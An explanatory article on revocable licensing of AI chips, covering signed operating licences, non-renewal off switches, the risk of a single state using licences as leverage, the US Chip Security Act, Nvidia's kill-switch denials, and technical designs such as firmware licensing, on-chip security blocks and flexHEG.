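# Shared and revocable licensing of AI chips: keeping an off switch out of one state's hands

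## Licensed AI chips and the hostage problem

On-chip licensing is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. An AI chip would work only while it holds a current *operating licence*, a digitally signed message that lets that chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Whoever signs the licences is the *licence authority*, which can be in a different country from the chip. A government that controls the signing can therefore switch off computers abroad, whether for an agreed safety reason or to get something it wants. Some researchers would divide the signing among several states so that no single state holds that power.

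### Why chips give anyone this much leverage

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Training a leading AI system means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, using huge quantities of data. One chip is far too slow for this, so developers spread the work over many chips wired together in a data centre. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical number for a frontier system, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can do. They also report that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold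 a year over the previous decade. Developers keep paying for more computing power because a model's performance improves fairly predictably as computing power, data and model size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

Few companies can make these chips. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which fabricates them, and ASML, one of the makers of the manufacturing equipment, with most of the supply chain in countries allied with the United States. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

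Licensing is conceivable because chip production is so concentrated. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate for every cutting-edge AI chip to carry such a mechanism. The concentration also means that a buyer whose chips stop working has few other suppliers. But the supplying states depend on others too, since no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The concentration also may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which a few manufacturers could build controls into everyone's hardware is already narrowing, while the controls still need years of development.

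### Signatures, and two kinds of licence

A digital signature depends on a pair of related numbers. The owner keeps one, the *private key*, secret and gives the other, the *public key*, to anyone who wants it. The owner combines the private key with a message to compute a third number, the signature, which fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the fit, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public key using ordinary computers.

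A phone manufacturer signs each software update with a private key that it keeps secret. Every phone carries the matching public key, uses it to check the signature, and installs the update only if the signature passes. A thief who takes the phone apart will find the public key, but can't use it to sign updates.

A licensed AI chip would check its licences in much the same way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small file with three entries: the identity of one chip, a serial number that prevents the owner from using the file twice, and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second would use them up in just under seven days. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the cycles to a counter,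 the *usage allowance*, which falls as the chip works. The chip halts when the counter reaches zero. The *licence lifetime* is the time a chip can run before it needs a new licence or an extension, here about a week.

An export licence is different from an operating licence, despite the similar name. It is a government's legal permission for a company to ship certain goods to a certain buyer, and officials and courts enforce it. Once the goods have crossed the border, the government can withdraw the permission or punish the seller, but the chips keep running. An operating licence is a file that the chip itself reads, and the owner needs new ones for as long as the chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues treat the two as unrelated, and technically they are, but a government could link them. CNAS suggested loading an early form of operating licence onto exported chips and tying it to the terms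 of the export licence, so that the chips could stop running if the buyer broke those terms.

### Why the off switch has to work by non-renewal

The obvious remote off switch, which lets a chip run normally until a signed "stop" message arrives, would fail against any owner who expected the message. The owner controls what reaches the chip, and can unplug the network cable, filter the traffic or move the machine into a shielded room. The signature proves who wrote the message but doesn't ensure that it is delivered.

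Designers therefore make the chip halt unless it keeps receiving a signed "continue" message, so an owner who blocks the messages shuts down his own chip. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. The owner cannot forge a message without the private key, so to run the chip without approval he would have to attack it physically or find a flaw in its software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls non-renewal the only reliable way to build any remote off switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same point about chips that are offline, shielded and in unknown locations.

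Non-renewal takes effect only when the current licence expires, so a chip with six days left runs for six more days, whatever the authority has decided. An owner who has saved up unused licences can keep the chip running longer. Petrie's 2024 design addresses this by letting regulators demand an *attestation*, a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences, before they issue more. Short licences let the authority stop a chip sooner but give the owner less warning.

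The other consequence is that a broken network link or a lost signing key will stop the chips just as a deliberate refusal would. Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback, and warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. A government can also refuse a licence by doing nothing, so it doesn't have to break into anything and can blame a technical delay.

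### The hostage problem

In a hypothetical example, State A is home to the company that designs the chips, and A's commerce ministry holds the only private key that can sign licences. State B has bought 100,000 of the chips, and its universities, its banks and its one large AI company depend on them. The two governments have agreed in writing that A will withhold licences only if somebody in B trains a model above a certain size without a safety test. Licences last 30 days, and for two years A routinely renews them every month.

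Then A's trade minister asks B to drop its tariff on A's cars, and mentions that next month's licences have not gone out yet. Nobody in B has trained anything forbidden. But B cannot sign licences for itself, it has little chance of replacing 100,000 chips within a month, and each day of negotiation brings its current licences closer to expiring. The threat may work without A stopping any chips. This is *hostage use*, which means withholding licences, or threatening to, in order to win concessions unrelated to the agreed purpose of the licensing.

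B's engineers would see the same thing, an allowance running down to zero, if A had refused for a better reason. Suppose a company in B really had trained an oversized model without the test. A's refusal would then enforce a rule that B itself had accepted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licensing for this kind of use, as a "pause button". Each chip would get a finite budget of computation, and governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development by not renewing it.

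Or suppose A had announced, without asking B, that its chips must not serve foreign armies, and then cut off a cluster at one of B's military laboratories. Here A is enforcing its own policy. B never agreed to the policy and may resent it. But the condition concerns the chips and their users, A could have published it before B bought anything, and B can get its licences back by moving the laboratory's work elsewhere. Petrie wrote the 2024 design largely to support policies of this kind, namely American export controls. The demand about car tariffs is extortion because A is not enforcing any rule about the chips, and B cannot get its licences back by changing how it uses them.

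So the difference lies in who made the rule and what B must do to end the refusal. Neither fact is visible in the hardware, and A can deliberately obscure both by announcing a "safety review" in public while its diplomats talk about cars in private. Some cases would be hard to classify even for an honest observer. If A demanded that B stop selling chipmaking machinery to one of A's rivals, A would call it security policy and B might well call it blackmail. Under the written agreement in the example, it would be hostage use, because the agreed purpose was testing large models. If the parties had never written down a purpose, it would be much harder to say whether the demand was hostage use.

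Licences suit this kind of pressure better than general rules because each one names a particular chip. According to Petrie and colleagues, a rule that is the same for every device gives the people who write it no easy way to single anyone out, whereas a licence authority can refuse to renew the licences for B's chips while renewing everyone else's, including its own. They suggest *baseline rules*, a limited set of uses that a chip always permits even after its licence has expired, and compare these to a bill of rights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that governments controlling such a system could use it for their own interests rather than for its original security goals.

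A has reasons to hold back. CNAS warned that far-reaching export controls could push chip supply chains away from American firms and alienate partner countries, and open extortion would presumably do both faster. But building a rival supply chain takes years, and B's licences run out in 30 days.

### Where the proposals came from

Licensing began as a tool for a single state. In January 2024 CNAS proposed a security module on each data-centre chip that would tie the chip's operation to a periodically renewed key "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)". The module was meant first for export control and possibly later for international agreements. Kulp and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, described a similar mechanism, "offline licensing", the same year. Petrie, who credits both groups with the idea, followed in April 2024 with a version that a chip maker could deliver as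 an update to firmware, the low-level software on a chip.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024 by Sastry and eighteen co-authors, suggests a way to share control. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge press release on the report, a "start switch" for AI training could be distributed among several parties, who would all have to consent to particularly risky training runs. A similar arrangement is used for nuclear weapons. The co-authors called their policy ideas exploratory.

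The start switch prevents any one party from starting something alone, which is not the danger B faces. If every party must consent, each can also refuse alone, so requiring state C's signature as well as A's would leave B with two governments that could stop its chips. The early technical work did not dwell on this. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, might sign each licence, but only as protection against a stolen key. The 2025 paper on embedded off-switches does not cover how to decide on authorisation, which it treats as out of scope.

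Sharing control among states became a central feature with the *flexHEG*, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Petrie and colleagues described in April 2025. A flexHEG is a tamper-resistant unit that holds an AI chip and a second processor that enforces updatable rules. Their design allows control by anyone from the chip's owner to a *quorum* of states, meaning that at least a fixed number of *key holders* must sign. Key holders are the states or organisations that each control one private key.

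### No such chips on public sale

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any company sells AI chips with this kind of licence system. Paid licences for ordinary chip features do exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions, but that is a sales arrangement between a company and its customers.

Research papers still describe licensing for AI chips as something to be built. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms puts enforcement inside the hardware among the least mature. It rates on-chip metering, which a usage allowance depends on, as plausible but without working prototypes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) lists kill switches and firmware licensing among existing proposals. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already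 had the most important security features for firmware-based licensing, and guessed in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia denied having any such switch, declaring that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In December it repeated the denial and extended it to hardware tracking. These are a seller's claims about its own products, and foreign customers would be slow to buy if it had said otherwise.

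Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and it already covers more than 100,000 of them. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that the tool was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia had described the software in May as read-only, with no changes to the configuration of the machine it runs on, so a chip in the wrong country might show up in the records but would keep working.

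## Why governments fear a foreign off switch

Governments were arguing about remotely shutting down AI hardware well before any licensed chips were on sale. Officials and journalists have used the phrase "kill switch" for an alleged hidden function in Nvidia's chips, a US bill about tracking exported chips, and a US order that cut foreigners off from two AI models. Each bears on chip licensing in a different way.

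### China's accusation over the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a version of its AI chips modified for the Chinese market. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking functions into its chips. It attributed the kill-switch claim to unnamed "experts in the field of artificial intelligence", which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

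In the denial Nvidia published in August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., went beyond the H20 and argued that nobody should ever build such a switch. Nvidia's processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres, and a built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack in all of them. Reber cited as a precedent the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but the government kept access through copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber added that the government's access was enough to undermine users' confidence.

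The comparison is partly fair, since both arrangements give a government power over equipment somebody else owns. But much of Reber's argument is against controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas a buyer of licensed chips would know about the licences from the start. The complaint about single points of failure applies to any scheme with one signing key, and the dispute over legitimacy is partly about whether a quorum solves that problem.

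Nvidia cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function, and the regulator had not publicly shown that it has one. But the regulator could point to a bill to put tracking functions into exported AI chips, which members of both parties in the US Congress had introduced before the accusation.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

That bill was the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The original version gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with an export licence would have to tell the government promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

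The 2025 bill permitted disabling chips but did not require it, though a finding by one official could have made it compulsory. The bill directed the Secretary to study additional mechanisms within a year, including ways to "modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips, which would cover slowing or stopping a smuggled chip. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the Secretary would have had to require it on exports within two years of completing the study. The permitted purposes included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary thought appropriate.

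The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), described the bill as a measure against smuggling to foreign adversaries. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The revision set later deadlines and weaker requirements than the original. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of tighter controls who disclaims legal expertise, compared the two texts. The deadline for the first mechanisms moved from 180 days to one year. The study of further mechanisms was due after two years instead of one, and the Secretary "may" rather than "shall" require what it recommended. Rehman calculated that stronger mechanisms might not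 become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. The revision also counted "periodic" inspections as a sufficient mechanism, and Rehman objected that an owner who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand.

In late June Huizenga offered the measure as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill, so members try to attach other legislation to it. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) loosened the duty again. The March version required chips to carry a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment required one only to the extent consistent with recommendations that the Secretary would first send to Congress.

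A company could meet the June requirement in several ways. Auditors could visit the data centre and count the chips, or a US-headquartered operator with secure control of the chips could periodically certify that they were all there. The chips could also respond to location checks over the internet, and the Secretary could accept other methods that gave good evidence that the chips had not been diverted.

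The internet check, which engineers call ping-based location verification, measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device can answer as if it were the chip.

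In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University about these methods. Feldgoise and two colleagues had assessed five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. They expected the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

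A failed check of this kind is a sign to officials that something may be wrong. It does not stop the chip, but a government could use the result as a reason to cut the owner off by other means.

### Does the bill forbid a kill switch?

Under the June amendment, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment's list of things to study also omits the 2025 bill's phrase about modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

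Under the clause, nobody could read the Act as an order to the Commerce Department to demand a kill switch. But the clause does not say that the Secretary may not demand one, which is how Congress would ordinarily write a ban. The same list of interpretive rules leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. In the later round of "enhanced" mechanisms, the Secretary may also examine any method considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation".

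A company would still have an argument against such a demand, because the mechanisms named in the June amendment all serve to show that a chip has not been diverted, and a kill switch does not show where a chip is. The most defensible reading is that the text requires evidence about diversion and neither requires nor forbids disabling chips.

Two other provisions matter to a foreign buyer. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and parties, taking American foreign policy objectives into account, and none of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. A foreign government already worried about American power over its chips would notice that the United States had exempted itself, even though neither provision creates an off switch.

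By July the measure was also heading for the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's office website. It was grouped with two other bills, one to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and one to push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Support grew in early December after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final defence bill included all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

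On 8 December the House released that text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, described its chip-security provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and reported no duty to disable them. The text was still a bill at that point, and whether an American law ends up neutral on kill switches, as the June amendment was, depends on the wording Congress enacts.

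### The industry's objection and Representative Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes its warning that rushing unproven security features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". But GeoComply, which checks where internet users are and might well profit from the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

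Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, disputes the first ground. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could build what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells the interview, gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

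Foster's account is one legislator's recollection of private talks about his own bill, but Nvidia's conduct fits it. In December 2025 the company announced that it had technology that could meet some of the requirements, and by the end of November 2026 it was making its location software compulsory for foreign cloud firms. These steps make it hard to keep claiming that chip tracking is infeasible. However, Foster's account concerns tracking, and is not evidence that Nvidia has built or offered a way to disable chips.

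The objection about trust is stronger because it does not depend on what the technology can do. China's regulator accused Nvidia of hidden controls when Congress had only proposed a tracking requirement. A seller legally required to add location checks will find it harder to persuade foreign customers that its government won't demand further controls.

### The June 2026 cut-off of American models

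The following summer the United States did cut off foreign users, without disabling any chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the legal basis was national security export controls and that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so these controls can apply to staff in a California office.

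Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, and said it did so to comply with the order. The order depended on citizenship, and an online company can estimate its customers' locations much more easily than it can determine their citizenship.

The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's public account, the method related to safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

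The administration reversed course before the end of June, so the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

The United States made this decision alone. It was not hostage use by the definition used here, since there is no public sign that Washington asked any government for a concession in return for restoring access. It also did not enforce an agreed rule, since no foreign government had accepted a condition that its citizens then broke. The alleged fault lay in the model, so a bank in Frankfurt could do nothing to bring itself back into compliance. This was not extortion, but that may not do much to reassure a customer that loses a service overnight for reasons it cannot influence.

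In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) considers the fears overblown. He reads the order as a knee-jerk response to the alleged jailbreak. In his view, the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than making its most profitable companies stop selling.

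That is a good argument about motive, but it is less reassuring about chip licensing, because the damage to American interests came partly from the order affecting Anthropic's domestic customers along with everyone else. A licence authority could refuse foreign chips alone and avoid most of that harm at home, though the lost foreign sales would remain a deterrent.

### How the allies reacted

G7 leaders met a few days after the order, and allies arrived unsettled. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the cut-off as confirming Europe's fears of a kill switch and further boosting its plans to depend less on foreign technology. Reiners reports that the Americans and Europeans discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. By October the scheme had not produced the assurance the Europeans wanted, and in his view American controls on frontier models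 had only tightened.

In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to play down talk of a kill switch. He wrote that "There is no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses, or asking for 30 days of testing before the release of a powerful technology, did not amount to one. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the cable, drawing on Reuters, which had reviewed it.

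This is consistent with what is publicly known about the hardware, since nobody has shown that Washington can remotely stop a chip in another country. But it does little to answer the complaint about June, when a letter to one company had the effect that foreign customers feared from an off switch. Diplomats could have offered those customers a promise about future access, or at least notice before the next interruption, but the quoted passages contain neither.

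The European Union asked for such a promise and did not get it. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allied countries. France had held up the decision until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign. According to Reiners, his first request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and he went home without even an informal assurance.

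The EU has since looked for other partners. Reiners describes plans for a partnership with Canada that would strengthen both sides' bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. He also expects European users to find Chinese open-weight models attractive. These models are cheaper to use than American ones, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, has dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological independence as backward. Reiners thinks Helberg did not address why Europeans want it.

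These steps are diplomatic and commercial. None of them gives a European government a say in whether an American company must cut off its customers.

### Willingness, mistrust and the missing switch

Cutting off a hosted service needs no special hardware. When someone in Frankfurt uses Fable 5, the request travels to computers that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic can decline to answer it. The US government can order the company to stop because Anthropic is within its jurisdiction. The December defence bill would add to these powers by requiring export licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official who spoke to Shepardson and Freifeld. A foreign company that rents computing time could then lose it through a legal decision, even if the chips had no built-in off switch.

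The June cut-off shows that an American administration was willing to interrupt a service used by its allies, on a Friday night and without agreeing the grounds with them. Anyone designing a licence authority with a single national key holder should expect that some future government will be equally abrupt. The cut-off is much weaker evidence of how likely a government is to use licences for blackmail, because it was one episode, it ended within weeks, and nobody is known to have tried to extract anything from it. It is also no evidence that licensed chips exist or would work.

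The H20 affair is evidence of mistrust, and a licensing scheme would meet the same suspicion. Even if its designers showed buyers the declared off switch, the list of key holders and the rules for refusing a licence, a buyer could still believe that the manufacturer had hidden a second switch.

Licences would make an interruption more gradual. Anthropic's customers lost access within hours. If a country's chips held 30-day licences with evenly spaced expiry dates, an 18-day refusal to renew them, the longest that the June dates allow, would stop three-fifths of the chips. The first would stop almost at once and the others day by day, leaving some time to negotiate or move urgent work.

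The customers would also have fewer alternatives. A European company that lost Fable 5 in June could switch to another provider, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. If the licences for those chips expired, the company couldn't run any model on them.

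## How a chip checks its licence and stops without one

O'Gara and colleagues divide a chip-licensing system into the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. All three sit inside a machine that belongs to the person they restrict, so much of the engineering goes into stopping the owner from reusing a licence, resetting the meter or bypassing the throttle.

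James Petrie wrote or co-wrote three of the most detailed designs: a firmware update for existing chips, a set of small locks built into new ones, and flexHEG, which adds a second processor. Most of the cost and timing estimates therefore come from someone who favours the idea.

### A firmware update for existing chips

When a chip with Petrie's 2024 firmware powers on, it first checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware, a step called secure boot. It also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum, stored in memory, that the owner cannot lower. Without this second check, the owner could reinstall an older version that the manufacturer signed but that has no licensing code.

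The chip then looks for a stored licence and checks four things. The device number must match its own, and the licence number must be higher than any it has used before. The allowance must be reasonable, which rules out a negative number. The signature must match the regulator's public key. The owner cannot replace that key because it is part of the firmware, but anyone with the firmware signing key could.

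If a check fails, the chip sends an error message and does no computing until it gets a valid licence. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used and tops up the usage allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Ideally, the owner could store several to avoid needless interruptions.

A licence measured in cycles has no fixed expiry date. The 10<sup>15</sup> cycles that last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second would last about eleven and a half days at 1 billion and less than six at 2 billion. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure to running time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that an owner could secretly leave chips unused and save the running time for later, and suggests usage reports as a remedy.

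A licence is a file that the chip's owner can easily copy. Only a record of used licences prevents the owner from loading the same one every week, so the record has to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner could save a copy of the record before using a licence and restore it afterwards. Signing the record doesn't help, since the old copy also has a genuine signature.

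Petrie prefers fuses, microscopic parts of the chip that change permanently when it writes to them. But an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept only 100 licences. To keep the chip running for five years, those licences would have to last at least 18 days on average, so the authority could not issue weekly ones even if it wanted to be able to stop the chip sooner. A chip with no suitable memory could instead generate a random number at start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it, which is the idea behind Petrie's later design.

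Any unused allowance is lost when the chip loses power, because storing it securely would require protected memory that the chip can rewrite. A chip that restarts on the second day of a week-long licence therefore needs a new licence immediately.

Petrie leaves open how the firmware would stop the chip. The chip need not stop completely. According to Ansari, RAND described a version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000, which might keep some essential services running but would end any large training run.

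The design's weakness is that everything depends on one piece of code. Petrie accepts that it is open to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. Software flaws are more dangerous at scale, because an owner who finds one can exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost. If the manufacturer signs a flawed release, owners who have not installed a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

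### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 design moves the locks into the circuits of a new chip. Thousands of small *security blocks* sit among the circuits that do the computing, each performing a simple function the chip needs. One block might handle part of an addition, and another might send data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If even one area of the chip stops working properly, the whole computation gives wrong results.

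Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its own usage allowance to zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip passes the number to its owner, who forwards it to the licence authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature, which serves as the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature fits the number, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
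5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its function.

An old licence is useless because it fits only an old number. For the same reason, the owner cannot collect licences for future restarts. This protection depends on the numbers never repeating, and with 128 binary digits each, they practically never will. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licences. The paper's inputs (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years) give only 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The larger count would fit 10,000 blocks per chip, but the chance is negligible with either count.

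The blocks take up very little space. The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows roughly 40,000 transistors for a whole block. At that size, 10,000 blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Design is the harder problem, because engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout, and a fault in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

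Petrie argues that so many locks would shift the odds against the attacker. The defender of a computer system usually has to stop every attack, while the attacker has to succeed only once. With the blocks, the attacker would have to get past thousands of separate circuits on every chip without damaging the functions they perform.

That argument works against an attacker who has to defeat the blocks one at a time. It is much weaker against a shared design flaw or a stolen signing key, either of which would defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different signature methods and, in some blocks, no cryptography.

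A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret binary digits, which the authority also has on file. To renew the licence, the authority has to supply 50 digits that the block picks at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 digits. An attacker who had collected every licence would then know about half of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25, which means trying up to 34 million combinations. That would take about a year if the block made each attempt take a second. Each restart reveals more of the secret, so a chip that restarts often would use it up sooner.

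With thousands of blocks, each renewal also requires a lot of data and many signatures. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes and need a billion signatures for each renewal, and Petrie's calculation assumes two renewals a day. O'Gara and colleagues list managing licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

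### A second processor with changeable rules

The firmware and the security blocks control whether a chip may run, and FlexHEG is meant to control what it runs as well. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues from August 2024, set out the first version. A second processor would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world. It could read the data and instructions going in and out, and could block them, leaving the chip with nothing to work on.

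Counting one chip's cycles does not help enforce a limit on the size of a training run, because the run is spread over thousands of chips. Simply adding up the chips' reports can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a neighbour, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them.

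Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each second processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to the data and send the whole list along with the results. The original chip's 2,000 operations then appear only once. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips already exchange. When the total reaches the limit, the second processors can stop the run.

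In the example, State A and State B had agreed to a rule about oversized models. With ordinary licences, A would have to learn of a forbidden training run by some other means and then withhold licences from the chips involved. Chips with flexHEG could stop the run themselves, so A would have less reason to withhold licences.

But flexHEG still needs licences if its rules are to change. New rules arrive as a firmware update signed by a quorum, and an owner who dislikes them could refuse to install it. So each licence states the oldest firmware version a chip may use. The second processor stops the chip if its firmware is older than that, or if too much time has passed since the last licence. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. A licence authority that wanted concessions could therefore threaten to stop flexHEG chips too, by withholding licences.

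Petrie and colleagues propose softening this with baseline rules in a version of the firmware that the chip always accepts. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that if that version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

If sensors in the enclosure detect a break-in, it erases the secret keys inside and permanently disables the AI chip, so the owner can't simply remove the second processor and keep using the chip. A cheaper enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it, which is enough if inspectors can visit and the parties can tolerate some delay. Enclosures that erase their keys have protected small security processors for decades, but those processors produce far less heat than an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the cooling has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a way in for tools. A false alarm could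 also destroy an expensive chip.

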